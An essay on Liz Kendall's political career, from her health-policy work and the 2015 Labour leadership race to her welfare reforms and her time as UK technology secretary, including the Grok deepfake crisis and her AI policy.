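# Liz Kendall's political career, from health policy to UK technology secretary

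## Education, health policy and the first years in Parliament, to 2015

Liz Kendall has been the Labour MP for Leicester West, in the English Midlands, since May 2010. She worked for think tanks, charities and ministers from 1993 to 2010, then spoke for Labour on health and social care in opposition until 2015, when she ran for the party leadership and lost. She returned to Labour's front bench in April 2020 under a new leader, Keir Starmer, and became Work and Pensions Secretary when the party won the general election of July 2024. In September 2025 Starmer moved her to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where she was responsible for AI policy. On 20 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dismissed her and abolished the department. She is now a backbencher, an MP without a government post.

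Before 2024 Kendall mostly worked as a special adviser or a shadow minister. A special adviser is a political appointee whom the state pays to advise a UK minister. The appointment ends automatically when the minister leaves office, according to the UK Government's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026). A shadow minister is an opposition MP whom the party leader appoints to question a particular government minister and speak for the party on that minister's subject. Shadow ministers have no department or budget, so their work is mostly arguing for or against policies.

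### Think tanks and Harriet Harman

Kendall took a first in history at Queens' College, Cambridge, in 1993. She then joined the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, to work on child development and early learning. In 1996 she became an adviser to Harriet Harman, a senior Labour MP. The author note in Kendall and Rachel Lissauer's *The Future Health Worker* (2003) lists her as Harman's special adviser from 1996 to 1998. That can't be quite right, because Labour had no ministers to advise until it won the May 1997 election. Her government job began after that, when Harman became Social Security Secretary. Powerbase's *UK Government Special Advisers 1997 Labour* lists Kendall as one of three advisers there.

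Kendall's job as a special adviser to Harman lasted about a year. Tony Blair dismissed Harman in 1998, and Kendall left too. Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, includes her in a list of special advisers who had left since the start of 1998, which a Cabinet Office minister gave MPs in March 1999. The list also names Andy Burnham as the replacement for a different adviser.

From there she went to the King's Fund, a health charity, as a fellow in public health, where, according to her website, she studied ways to reduce local health inequalities. She then returned to the IPPR as an associate director in charge of research on health and social care. She published *The Future Patient* in 2001, *From Welfare to Wellbeing*, on social care, in 2002, and *An Equal Start?*, on support in pregnancy and a baby's first year, in 2003.

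She also sought the Labour candidacy in Chesterfield for the 2001 general election but was not selected. Labour's candidate was Reg Race, who lost to the Liberal Democrats. Some accounts wrongly state that Kendall stood and lost.

### What she argued about the NHS

*The Future Health Worker* came out in June 2003 and is a good guide to Kendall's thinking before she had a party line to defend. The NHS employed 1.25 million people and spent about two thirds of its money on them, but Kendall and Lissauer complained that successive governments had put most of their effort into reorganising its structures. Kendall and Lissauer found little evidence that this helped patients. They also cited research suggesting that only one clinician in five was aware of any major structural change since 1997.

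They wanted governments to change how staff worked, and to judge the changes by whether patients got better care. Their definition of good care had five parts:

- it is safe and effective
- it promotes health as well as treating illness
- it joins up different services
- it informs patients and shares decisions with them
- it is quick and convenient.

In their view, the Labour government of the time had concentrated on safety and speed and neglected much of the rest. Research suggested that doctors need about 20 minutes to involve a patient properly in a decision, but few had that long. Ministers had put only £3 million into the Expert Patient programme, which encouraged people to take a larger part in their own care.

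Under the proposals, different professions would train together, and new kinds of practitioner would work across health and social care. The government would review doctors' separate pay negotiations, which made it hard to pay nurses fairly when they took over doctors' tasks. Patients and doctors might agree "contracts" setting out what each owed the other, though patients who broke one would not lose their care, according to Public Finance's *IPPR calls for new roles for health care workers*.

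Gill Morgan, chief executive of the NHS Confederation, backed the findings, but there are two reasons for caution. Kendall and Lissauer criticised structural reform for its thin evidence, then recommended joint training while conceding that evidence for its effectiveness was also lacking, though they did ask for more evaluation. They also proposed a much bigger role for pharmacists in a project that the pharmacy chains Boots and Lloydspharmacy had helped to pay for. They took sole responsibility for their views, and the case for pharmacists may well be sound.

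### Dating the Hewitt years

The second minister Kendall worked for was Patricia Hewitt, the MP for Leicester West. Hewitt was Trade and Industry Secretary from 2001 to 2005 and Health Secretary from 2005 to 2007, according to the Institute for Government's *Ministers reflect* (2016). By the usual account, Kendall joined Hewitt at Trade and Industry in 2001 and followed her to Health.

The 2001 date looks wrong. In July of that year Hewitt told MPs that she had appointed one special adviser, Jim Godfrey (Hansard, 2001). Kendall was still at the IPPR in mid-2003, and she isn't listed under Trade and Industry in the government's lists of special advisers for February and July 2004. She first appears as Hewitt's adviser in the list for 21 July 2005 (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2005), when Hewitt was at Health. So if Kendall was a special adviser at Trade and Industry, it was probably for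 a few months between July 2004 and Hewitt's move in 2005. She may have helped Hewitt earlier in a role that the lists didn't cover.

Kendall also directed the Maternity Alliance, a charity for pregnant women and new parents, more likely in the gap between her jobs at the IPPR and with Hewitt than before 2001, as some accounts have it. The author note of June 2003 lists her King's Fund and Harman jobs but not the charity. At the Maternity Alliance she campaigned for better maternity and paternity rights and for more rights to flexible working, one of Hewitt's causes as a minister.

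In July 2005, Kendall was the only special adviser at the Department of Health, where Hewitt's predecessor had had three a year earlier. The best-known measure of Hewitt's time there was the ban on smoking at work and in enclosed public places, in the Health Act 2006. Kendall worked on the ban, but it is hard to know how much she shaped it, because advisers give their advice in private and ministers answer for the result. When she later praised the ban in Parliament, she credited Hewitt.

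After Hewitt left the government in 2007, Kendall became director of the Ambulance Service Network, where she stayed until 2010. She worked with patients' groups and NHS staff on access to emergency care.

### Leicester West and the maiden speech

Hewitt gave up her seat at the 2010 general election. Labour picked Kendall from an all-women shortlist to succeed her, as the History of Parliament's *Liz Kendall* notes. She won on 6 May with 13,745 votes (38.4%) and a majority of 4,017, according to UK Parliament's *Liz Kendall Elections won*. Nationally, Labour lost power to a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats.

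Kendall gave her maiden speech on 10 June in a debate on poverty (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 2010). After describing the constituency and paying tribute to Hewitt, she praised Labour's record there, saying that the longest waits for an operation had fallen from 18 months in 1997 to 18 weeks and that new children's centres were helping families with young children. But she said more than a third of children in Leicester West were still growing up in homes where nobody worked. A child born in one of its poorer districts was still more likely than a better-off child to die before the age of five and to leave school without qualifications.

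Her main remedy was education, starting in the earliest years. In the same debate, Gregg McClymont, another new Labour MP, emphasised well-paid, secure jobs instead, arguing that they reduced poverty and that the coalition's early spending cuts would destroy them. Kendall cared about jobs too, but she told the House that Leicester, where a third of jobs were in the public sector, couldn't rely on public services for most of its new ones. She wanted more modern manufacturing. She also said that society had barely begun to deal with the care of older people.

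Kendall promised not to oppose the government "for the sake of it". She said she would support the pupil premium, extra school money for deprived areas, provided that ministers didn't pay for it by cutting other vital programmes. But she would fight the plan to scrap the future jobs fund, which was helping young people in her constituency into work.

### Care as a universal service

Kendall joined the Commons Education Committee in July 2010 and became a shadow health minister on 8 October, five months after entering Parliament, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Liz Kendall*. A former colleague told the New Statesman that Kendall had to be useful to Labour's new leadership without betraying what she and her colleagues had done in government.

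Kendall set out her position most fully in a chapter of *The Purple Book* (2011), a collection of essays from Progress, a Labour group of which she was a vice-chair. She argued that childcare and care for older people should become universal public services, as much a part of national life as schools and the NHS. Families on low and middle incomes were short of time as well as money, she wrote. They couldn't afford for one partner to stop working, and often couldn't afford the care that would let both work. Tax credits help families with money but don't add nursery places or care workers.

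This led her to conclude, awkwardly for a Labour MP, that if money was tight the party should reconsider the balance between spending on tax credits and benefits and spending on care services. She drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that income matters for what it enables people to do. She also saw a political advantage in services, which a later government would find harder to take away because voters can see them.

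I'm not sure the political reason survives her own evidence.

According to the same chapter, 250 Sure Start children's centres, a highly visible service, were due to close in 2011, the year after Labour lost power. She gave no overall cost and did not say which payments might shrink to fund the new services.

Kendall proposed a pilot called Teach Early Years First, which would recruit strong graduates into childcare as the charity Teach First had recruited them into difficult schools. She wanted more care to come from mutuals and social enterprises, such as an employee-owned company in Sunderland whose 300 staff provided 7,000 hours of care a week. For older people, she backed talks with the coalition on the proposal by Andrew Dilnot's commission to cap what anyone pays towards care at between £35,000 and £50,000. She also proposed a longer period of leave reserved for fathers, modelled on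 Iceland's.

On 7 October 2011 Ed Miliband, then Labour leader, made Kendall shadow minister for care and older people, with a seat at shadow cabinet meetings. A Commons exchange a year later, about early years rather than care, shows how she argued from a budget line to its local effect. Councils received an early intervention grant, which included the money for Sure Start. *The Purple Book* chapter had already recorded cuts to the grant of 11% in one year and 7.5% in the next. Ministers now planned to move the funding for two-year-olds' nursery places from the grant to the schools budget. Parallel Parliament's *A-level Reform* (2012) records Kendall telling the schools minister, David Laws, on 29 October 2012 that this meant a further 27% cut to the grant and a loss of £4 million in 2013 for her own city, Leicester. She objected to the reduction in the grant, though a minister could fairly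 reply that the money moved to another budget would still be spent on children.

Kendall campaigned against 15-minute home care visits and exploitative zero-hours contracts, which guarantee care workers no hours. In an article for Progress, *Taken together the changes in care Labour has promised will be transformative*, she promised that Labour would end both and attacked the coalition for taking £3.7 billion out of council care budgets. But longer visits cost more, so a council with the same budget would have to help fewer people, and Kendall had written in 2011 that Labour could not promise to reverse every cut.

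Kendall proposed to get round this through prevention, by helping people earlier and running health and social care together so that fewer of them ended up in hospital. The 2011 chapter cites an estimate that each £1 spent on integrated care saves the NHS £2.65. But the figure comes from Turning Point, which provides care services, and a saving to the NHS does not automatically reach the council that paid for the care. Kendall held the brief until September 2015, when she left the front bench after the leadership contest, and took it up again in 2020.

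## From the 2015 leadership contest to Work and Pensions Secretary, 2015 to 2025

### The leadership contest

Labour lost the May 2015 general election and Ed Miliband resigned. Kendall, who had been an MP for five years, announced on 10 May that she would stand to replace him. Two of her rivals, Andy Burnham and Yvette Cooper, had sat in the last Labour cabinet, and Burnham had been her senior in the party's health team since 2011. The fourth candidate was Jeremy Corbyn, a left-wing backbencher.

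Kendall argued that Labour had lost because voters didn't trust it on the economy, and that it could do even worse in 2020. She told political journalists in May that it was a "fantasy" to think the public had moved left, as Grice reported in *Labour has 'no God-given right to exist'* (2015). She criticised Miliband's promises to freeze energy prices and cut tuition fees. She said she would support any school that taught well, including free schools, which the state funds but councils don't run. She also promised to spend 2% of national income on defence, a commitment the Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, was refusing to make.

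Her position on welfare did her the most harm in the party. Harriet Harman, Kendall's former boss and then the acting leader, had decided that Labour would not oppose a government bill cutting benefits, including child tax credits for future claimants. Kendall was the only candidate to endorse that decision, according to the BBC's *What is Liz Kendall's programme for government?* She said Labour should not oppose the bill unless the party could show how to pay for the alternative. She also backed the government's cap on a household's total benefits of £23,000 a year in London and £20,000 elsewhere.

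She tried to hold her own promises to the same standard. She would fund an extra £1 billion for early years education by reversing a cut in inheritance tax. Money to restore working tax credits and raise public sector pay would come from a review of £100 billion of tax reliefs, which the Labour MP Margaret Hodge was carrying out for her. But Hodge hadn't finished, so nobody knew which reliefs would be cut. The promise on tax credits was also a change from 2011, when Kendall suggested moving money from tax credits into care services.

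Kendall's best-known pledge was a "living wage society". She proposed widening the remit of the Low Pay Commission, which advises on the minimum wage, so that it also worked with employers and unions on raising pay. Chakelian (2015), in *Labour leadership hopeful Liz Kendall has pledged a "Living Wage society"*, called this her most concrete commitment so far. The plan encouraged firms to pay a living wage but did not oblige them to. Kendall also wanted workers on company boards. She promised care workers higher wages, pay for travel time between clients and an end to uniform charges (LabourList, *Kendall sets out plans to deal with the five big issues*, 2015).

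The press understandably called Kendall the Blairite candidate, after Tony Blair. She was pro-business and liked free schools, and her backers included Alan Milburn, John Hutton and John Reid, who had all served in Blair's cabinets. The frontbenchers Chuka Umunna, Tristram Hunt, Emma Reynolds and Gloria De Piero also supported her. But she had support from outside the Blairite camp too, including from Maurice Glasman, whose Blue Labour group was critical of Blair's enthusiasm for markets. Kendall called herself a moderniser and said such labels belonged to the past. "I'm not a Blairite candidate, I'm my own candidate," she told the BBC in June, according to The Guardian's *Labour's Liz Kendall* (2015).

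By most accounts Morgan McSweeney ran her campaign. He later ran Keir Starmer's, which won, and became Starmer's chief of staff in Downing Street.

Corbyn won on 12 September with an outright majority. Kendall came last.

| Candidate | Votes | Share of all votes | Share among full members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Corbyn | 251,417 | 59.5% | 49.6% |
| Andy Burnham | 80,462 | 19.0% | 22.7% |
| Yvette Cooper | 71,928 | 17.0% | 22.2% |
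| Liz Kendall | 18,857 | 4.5% | 5.5% |

A change in the voting rules helps to explain the size of Corbyn's win but not Kendall's defeat. For the first time, anyone who supported Labour could pay £3 to vote, and 84% of those who did chose Corbyn, but Kendall did almost as badly among full members. Tactical voting doesn't explain her defeat either. Voters ranked the candidates, so someone who liked Kendall best but expected her to lose could still put her first without wasting their vote.

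Another explanation is inexperience, but Corbyn had never been a minister or a shadow minister.

The remaining explanation is what she told members and how she said it. Grice noted in *Labour leadership contest* (2015) that by August some Labour critics were calling her a Tory. She responded with five causes, including low pay and inequality from birth, but voting opened less than two weeks later, after members had spent three months hearing from her about what Labour had got wrong. She may still have been right about the wider electorate. The next two elections don't settle that question, because Labour under Corbyn gained seats in 2017 and lost heavily in 2019.

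### The backbenches and the return

Kendall had said she would not serve under Corbyn, and she left the front bench when he won. In 2016 she supported Owen Smith's failed attempt to replace him.

Kendall spent a year on the Commons housing and local government committee, then sat on the science and technology committee from 27 March 2018 to 6 November 2019, according to TheyWorkForYou. The science and technology committee published a report on the use of algorithms in decision-making in May 2018, two months after she joined, but most of the work was probably done by the time she arrived. In January 2019 it published a report on social media and young people's health, which recommended that social media companies have a legal duty of care towards young users.

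Starmer gave Kendall back the social care brief in April 2020 and made her shadow work and pensions secretary in September 2023. She became Work and Pensions Secretary when Labour won the July 2024 election.

Her first big plan was the *Get Britain Working* white paper of November 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 26th November 2024* (2024), she told MPs that she wanted to turn "a Department of welfare into a genuine Department for work", with 80% of working-age people in jobs. The plan came with £240 million and included the Youth Guarantee, which offered everyone aged 18 to 21 employment support, training or an apprenticeship. Kendall also co-chaired the government's Child Poverty Taskforce with the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson. Before the taskforce had finished its strategy, ministers extended free school meals to all households on Universal Credit, which Kendall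 said would take 100,000 children out of poverty.

### The March 2025 green paper

The reform that dominated her time at the department involved two benefits. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of disability or long-term illness, whether or not the person works. An assessor awards points for difficulty with ten daily living activities and two mobility activities. In early 2025, eight points for daily living entitled a claimant to £3,800 a year and twelve to £5,600, according to the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that forecasts the UK's public finances. About 3.7 million people received PIP.

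Universal Credit is the main benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work. A single person aged 25 or over got a standard allowance of £91 a week. People whose health severely limited their ability to work also got a health element of £97 a week. Kendall told MPs in her *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions speech* (2025) of 18 March that the health element was worth double the standard allowance. That was a slip, as the two payments were nearly equal. But someone who got both had about twice as much as someone who got only the allowance, and so had a strong reason not to be classed as fit for work.

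The green paper she published that day, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Pathways to Work* (2025), set out these main changes:

- From November 2026, claimants would need at least four points in a single activity to get the daily living part of PIP.
- From April 2026, new claimants would get a health element of £50 a week. Existing claimants would stay on £97, with no rise for inflation until 2029/30.
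- The standard allowance would rise faster than inflation, to £98 a week in 2026/27.
- In 2028 the government would scrap the separate test for the health element and use the PIP assessment for both benefits.
- By 2029/30 the government would spend an extra £1 billion a year on helping sick and disabled people into work.

The four-point rule was the harshest of these. Someone with moderate difficulty in six activities who scored two points in each got the higher rate, with twelve points in total. Under the new rule, that person would lose all £5,600.

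Kendall based her case on work and cost. She said 2.8 million people were out of work because of long-term sickness, and that the system gave up on them once it had classed them as unable to work. She pointed to Work Choice, an earlier scheme for disabled people, whose participants were 40% more likely than a comparison group to be in work eight years later. Annual spending on working-age sickness and disability benefits had risen by £20 billion since the pandemic and was heading for £70 billion, and there were 1,000 new PIP awards a day. She argued that if this went on, the public would stop supporting the system and the people who could never work would suffer most.

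I think the argument about work is good for the health element but weak for PIP. People keep PIP when they take a job, so taking it away changes their incentives much less, as the OBR pointed out in *The potential impacts of welfare reforms that have not been incorporated*. Yet most of the savings came from PIP, where Kendall had to rely mainly on the argument about cost.

### Savings and poverty

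Kendall told MPs that the package would save over £5 billion in 2029/30. A week later, the OBR's provisional figure was £4.8 billion, even after further cuts by the chancellor, Rachel Reeves. Reeves reduced the rise in the standard allowance by £1 a week, according to the BBC's *Reeves squeezes benefits as 2025 growth forecast halved*, and froze the new £50 rate.

These changes made it harder to present the reform as a matter of principle. In his opening remarks on the *Spring Statement 2025* (2025), Paul Johnson, director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, asked why it was right to halve the health element one week and to halve and freeze it the next. Reeves's whole package, including the benefit cuts, left her with a margin of £9.9 billion against her main borrowing rule, exactly what she had in October.

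The savings were also very uncertain. If nobody changed their behaviour, the four-point rule would take the daily living payment from 1.5 million people and save £7.9 billion. The OBR assumed that many of them would score four points at assessment or win on appeal, because so much depends on the assessor's judgement. This reduced the number losing the payment to 800,000 and the saving to £3.9 billion.

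The Department for Work and Pensions' *Spring Statement 2025 health and disability benefit reforms* (2025), published with the Spring Statement on 26 March, estimated that the reforms would leave an extra 250,000 people, including 50,000 children, in relative poverty by 2029/30. About 3.2 million families would lose an average of £1,720 a year, and 96% of them included a disabled person. Another 3.8 million families would gain an average of £420, mostly from the higher standard allowance.

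Ministers objected that these figures left out anyone who found work because of the reforms. The figures did omit them, because the government hadn't given the OBR enough detail to estimate how many there would be. The Resolution Foundation's *No workaround* (2025) calculated that more than half of the extra £1.9 billion planned for employment support over four years would arrive in the final year, after many people had lost benefits.

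Critics also thought the estimate was too low because it counted cancelling the previous government's planned benefit cuts as a gain. The department had compared the reform with a future in which those cuts went ahead, although the High Court had ruled the consultation on them unlawful and Labour had dropped them. Without that gain, the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, put the increase in poverty at 340,000, according to the Bristol Poverty Institute's *Poverty and Benefit Cuts*. The objection seems fair, because claimants would compare their income with what they were already getting.

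The figure for children was especially awkward for Kendall because she was joint chair of the Child Poverty Taskforce. Save the Children's *Response* (2025) called the increase a political choice.

### The revolt and the vote

The government introduced the bill on 18 June. Within days more than 120 Labour MPs had signed an amendment to stop it, enough to defeat the government if they voted with the opposition. Kendall made concessions before the debate. The four-point rule would now apply only to new PIP claims. Combined Universal Credit payments would keep up with inflation for people already on the health element and for new claimants with severe lifelong conditions. She brought forward £300 million of employment support and promised that disabled people would help Stephen Timms, the disability minister, run a review of the PIP assessment. The department cut its poverty estimate to 150,000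 in *Spring statement social security changes*.

This won over many of the rebels but not all. In the debate on 1 July, Rachael Maskell, the Labour MP for York Central, moved another amendment to block the bill, with the support of 138 organisations of deaf and disabled people. She said that the government had not formally consulted disabled people on the bill, and that protecting current claimants would not help those who became disabled later. She told MPs about a constituent who had said it would be better if he weren't here. Westminster Brief's *Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill* (2025) contains the full exchanges.

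MPs also repeatedly asked Kendall why she would not wait for the results of Timms's review, which would finish in autumn 2026, when the four-point rule would start that November. Kendall replied that a proper review would take time and that ministers would act on its findings as soon as they could. She defended separate rules for new and existing claimants by saying that the Conservatives had done the same.

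A few hours later the government abandoned the rule. Timms interrupted a backbencher's speech to announce that ministers would remove clause 5, the part of the bill on PIP, and change eligibility only after his review. Andy McDonald, a Labour MP, asked what the House was supposed to be voting on. Another, Peter Lamb, who ended up voting for the bill, said he had come to vote against it but that without clause 5 there was nothing left to vote on, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill*.

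MPs rejected Maskell's amendment by 328 votes to 149 and passed the bill by 335 to 260. Even after the concessions, 49 Labour MPs voted against the bill, as *How every MP voted on Labour's welfare bill* (2025) shows. The Conservatives also voted against it, but did so because they wanted deeper cuts.

The four-point rule had accounted for £3.9 billion of the £4.8 billion saving, and protecting existing claimants on the health element used up part of the rest, so there can't have been much left. Timms told MPs that his review was not meant to save money.

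The department's July update of *Spring statement social security changes* (2025) now estimated that the bill would leave 50,000 fewer people in poverty. But it still counted the cancellation of the previous government's cuts as a gain, so the estimate is weak evidence that the bill would make people better off than they were.

The remaining cut was to the health element for new claimants. Richard Burgon, one of the rebels, said on 9 July that it would take £2 billion from 750,000 sick and disabled people on low incomes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill Debate* (2025). Citizens Advice's *Not so universal* objected that the government had never consulted on it. MPs passed the bill that evening by 336 votes to 242.

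The bill became law on 3 September as the Universal Credit Act 2025. From April 2026, most new claimants of the health element would get about £50 a week, roughly half the old rate. Existing claimants, people with severe lifelong conditions and people who are terminally ill would still get the higher rate, and the standard allowance would rise faster than inflation for four years. The Act did not change PIP. On 5 September, Starmer moved Kendall to DSIT.

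## Technology secretary, September 2025 to July 2026

### The department and its new minister

Starmer moved Kendall in the reshuffle that followed the resignation of his deputy, Angela Rayner. The benefit revolt two months earlier may well be why she lost Work and Pensions, but it doesn't explain why Starmer chose her for DSIT. Kendall told MPs that he wanted her background in public service reform, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). She had plenty of experience in that area, but her experience of technology policy came mostly from her 19 months on the Commons science and technology committee.

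DSIT combined staff from the former business and culture departments and the Cabinet Office. It paid for research, ran the government's shared digital services and made policy on AI and online safety. Its research budget was £58.5 billion over four years, of which £38.6 billion went through UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science. George Freeman, a Conservative former science minister, told Kendall in December 2025 that DSIT was starting to look like an AI department rather than a research one. She replied that life sciences were integral to the government's plans for growth.

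The department also included the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models before and after release for serious risks, such as helping with cyberattacks. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set it up, and Kendall gave Sunak credit for it. AISI's staff tell developers how to strengthen their safeguards, but they depend on the developers' cooperation. Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior civil servant, told a House of Lords committee that companies had responded well and changed their models (Science and Technology Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). He added that much of the discussion had to stay private, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the arrangement works.

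Kendall told MPs on 3 December that she had three priorities. The first was economic growth, and the second was using AI and other digital technology to improve public services. The third combined online safety for children with training for adults, because she thought people would need both before they could benefit from AI. She said her priorities were fully in line with those of her predecessor, Peter Kyle, but she added a drive to get more women into technology, starting with a Women in Tech Taskforce.

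### Grok

A month later, Kendall faced a crisis over Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. In December, X had launched an image-editing feature for Grok, and people used it to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 190 a minute, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures come from a letter that 48 MPs later sent to Kendall (TheyWorkForYou, *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery*, 2026).

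On 12 January, Kendall described some of the images in her *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, which looks for child abuse material online, had reported criminal images of children as young as 11. Other reports described pictures of women tied up, bruised and covered in blood. X had responded by limiting the feature to paying subscribers, which Kendall called "insulting to victims".

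Much of this was already illegal. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent, or threatening to, was a crime, and the Online Safety Act required platforms to take active steps to keep such images off their services. A 2025 law had also made it a crime to create or request one, but the government had not yet brought that offence into force. Kendall announced that it would do so that week, and that platforms would have to act against the creation of these images as well as their sharing. She also promised to ban companies from supplying "nudification" tools, designed to make intimate images of people without their consent. By July she was listing that ban among the laws Parliament had passed, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

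Some MPs wanted the government to leave X altogether. Kendall refused for the time being, because 19 million people in Britain used it and more than a quarter of them relied on it as their main source of news.

Ofcom, the media regulator, opened an investigation into X on the day of her statement. It would examine whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, taken steps to stop users seeing illegal images and removed such images quickly (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block the site. Kendall said the investigation must not take "months and months".

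Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, afterwards congratulated Kendall on standing up to Musk and winning. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), however, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images on request, even when users said the people in them had not consented.

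The law also limited the investigation. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI, which developed Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in the case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Online Safety Act covers X because its users share posts, but it doesn't cover every chatbot that people use on their own. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom warned about this gap. By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows that it had narrowed the investigation to illegal content after X fixed a fault that let unverified users see pornography. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

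The 48 MPs wrote to Kendall on 3 February to ask for a law specifically on AI, with rules that would apply before a product's launch and make developers build in safety from the start. Most were Labour, including Richard Burgon, one of the benefit rebels. They thanked her for acting quickly but argued that 11 days had been long enough for enormous harm. They also pointed out that the ban on nudification tools would not cover Grok, which has many other uses.

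The Online Safety Act already required X to reassess the risks before making a significant change, so poor enforcement may partly explain the failure. But X didn't need anyone's approval to launch the feature, and the MPs were right that Ofcom could only react.

### The Bloomberg speech

Kendall gave her first speech on AI as technology secretary on 28 January. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), she argued that Britain shouldn't try to build more data centres than the US or China but could win the race to adopt AI. She reasoned that the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were the ones that used them most widely, which weren't always the ones that invented them. She wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

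She compared this with British Olympic sport. Britain won a single gold medal in 1996 but came second in the medal table in 2016, after the most successful sports got the most money. The comparison works for investing in promising AI companies but less well for adoption, which depends on ordinary firms, including weak ones. Mian told the Lords committee in March that businesses across the economy were adopting AI less than DSIT had expected.

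"Some jobs will go," Kendall said in the same speech, though she expected new ones to replace them. She acknowledged worries about entry-level graduate jobs in finance, business and law, and about work in shops and hospitality. To address these, a Future of Work Unit in DSIT would collect evidence on AI and jobs and draw up a plan with the Treasury and the departments for work, education and business. The CBI, which represents employers, and the TUC, which represents trade unions, agreed to advise the unit.

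In March Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a DSIT minister until the September reshuffle, asked how many people the unit employed and whether it would do more than research. Kendall said it was right to be sceptical about an internal unit and promised action. Mian said the team was growing but gave no number.

Kendall also raised the government's target for training workers in AI skills by 2030 from 7.5 million to 10 million, about a third of the workforce. At least 2 million of them would be in small and medium-sized businesses. She called this the biggest plan of its kind since Harold Wilson's Open University, though some of the new courses took 20 minutes and an Open University degree can take years.

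The number of people who had taken a course is also unclear. In January Kendall said more than a million courses had been delivered. In March she told the Lords committee the government had "already done 1 million" of its 10 million people. Those are different measures, since one person can take several courses.

Baroness Nicholson asked about people who lose their jobs and need to retrain for something other than AI. Kendall talked mostly about AI skills. A short course may help an accountant adapt to a changing job, but it's unlikely to help much if the job is gone.

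### Sovereign AI and the case against a pause

Kendall launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund for British AI companies, on 16 April. She said in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026) that an independent committee would choose the investments without interference from ministers and move as fast as a private venture capital fund. Its chair, James Wise, came from the venture capital firm Balderton Capital. Companies could also get free time on the UK's largest supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and help with the legal costs of becoming a UK company.

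The fund's first investment was in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure. Its second, made alongside the state-owned British Business Bank, was in Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, formerly a leading scientist at Google DeepMind.

She explained the thinking behind the fund on 28 April in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), she said that AI sovereignty for Britain meant depending less on others in the areas that mattered most and having more leverage over how AI develops. Britain would get that leverage by becoming a partner that other countries couldn't do without. So the government would back British companies in fields where they were already strong and work more closely with "middle powers" such as Canada, Japan and Germany. She said that some countries understood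 sovereignty as making everything themselves, from energy and chips to models, but Britain would still use foreign technology and welcome foreign investment.

This aim is realistic for a country of Britain's size but hard to measure. In December Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Kendall how anyone could tell whether Britain had a sovereign capability, and she offered to reply in writing. In July she told MPs that Britain did not yet have enough control or leverage.

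AISI was her best example of leverage. Earlier in April the US company Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, could discover previously unknown weaknesses in software. Kendall said that AISI had tested the model and verified the claims, and that other countries now wanted to work with Britain on AI security. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Still, AISI could test a leading American model soon after its announcement, which few governments could do.

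Kendall ended the speech by rejecting calls to pause AI, including some from Parliament. She said a pause would be "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because other countries would keep developing AI and use it to their own advantage.

That is a good argument against Britain stopping alone, but PauseAI, the best-known campaign group, wants an international agreement to stop training the most powerful models until developers can make them safe. If every country stopped together, Britain wouldn't give its rivals an advantage. Kendall didn't raise two much harder questions for the campaigners: whether the US and China would sign such an agreement, and whether inspectors could catch anyone who broke it.

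### Chips and children

In June Kendall followed the fund with a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan to support British companies that design AI chips. She had made the case for it at RUSI, arguing that the world market for AI chips was growing by 30% a year and might reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, so a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion. The 5% share was an aspiration rather than a forecast.

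Her stronger argument was that AI now needs different chips for different tasks, which gives new companies a chance to enter the market. The government had already offered £100 million through an advance market commitment, a promise of public money for chips that reach an agreed standard. A young company can use that promise to attract private investors. Kendall also cited Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, as proof that Britain could succeed in hardware. But SoftBank, a Japanese group, owns most of Arm, so a successful British company can still end up under foreign control.

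The other big decision in June was to ban social media companies from serving under-16s. Kendall had been wary of this kind of measure. In December she told MPs that she opposed banning smartphones until 16, and asked how children would cope if they had nothing until then. The same worry applies to a social media ban, although a smartphone ban goes further.

Kendall launched a consultation on children's lives online in March 2026, and by July she counted the ban on social media for children among her three proudest achievements. She told MPs that parents were "crying out for help" and that a ban was simple for them to apply. She also argued that the companies had failed to make their platforms safe despite many chances. She admitted that some children would get round the ban, as they had in Australia, so platforms would still have to meet their existing duties to protect them. She expected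 the main benefit to come later, as children grew up not expecting to be on social media.

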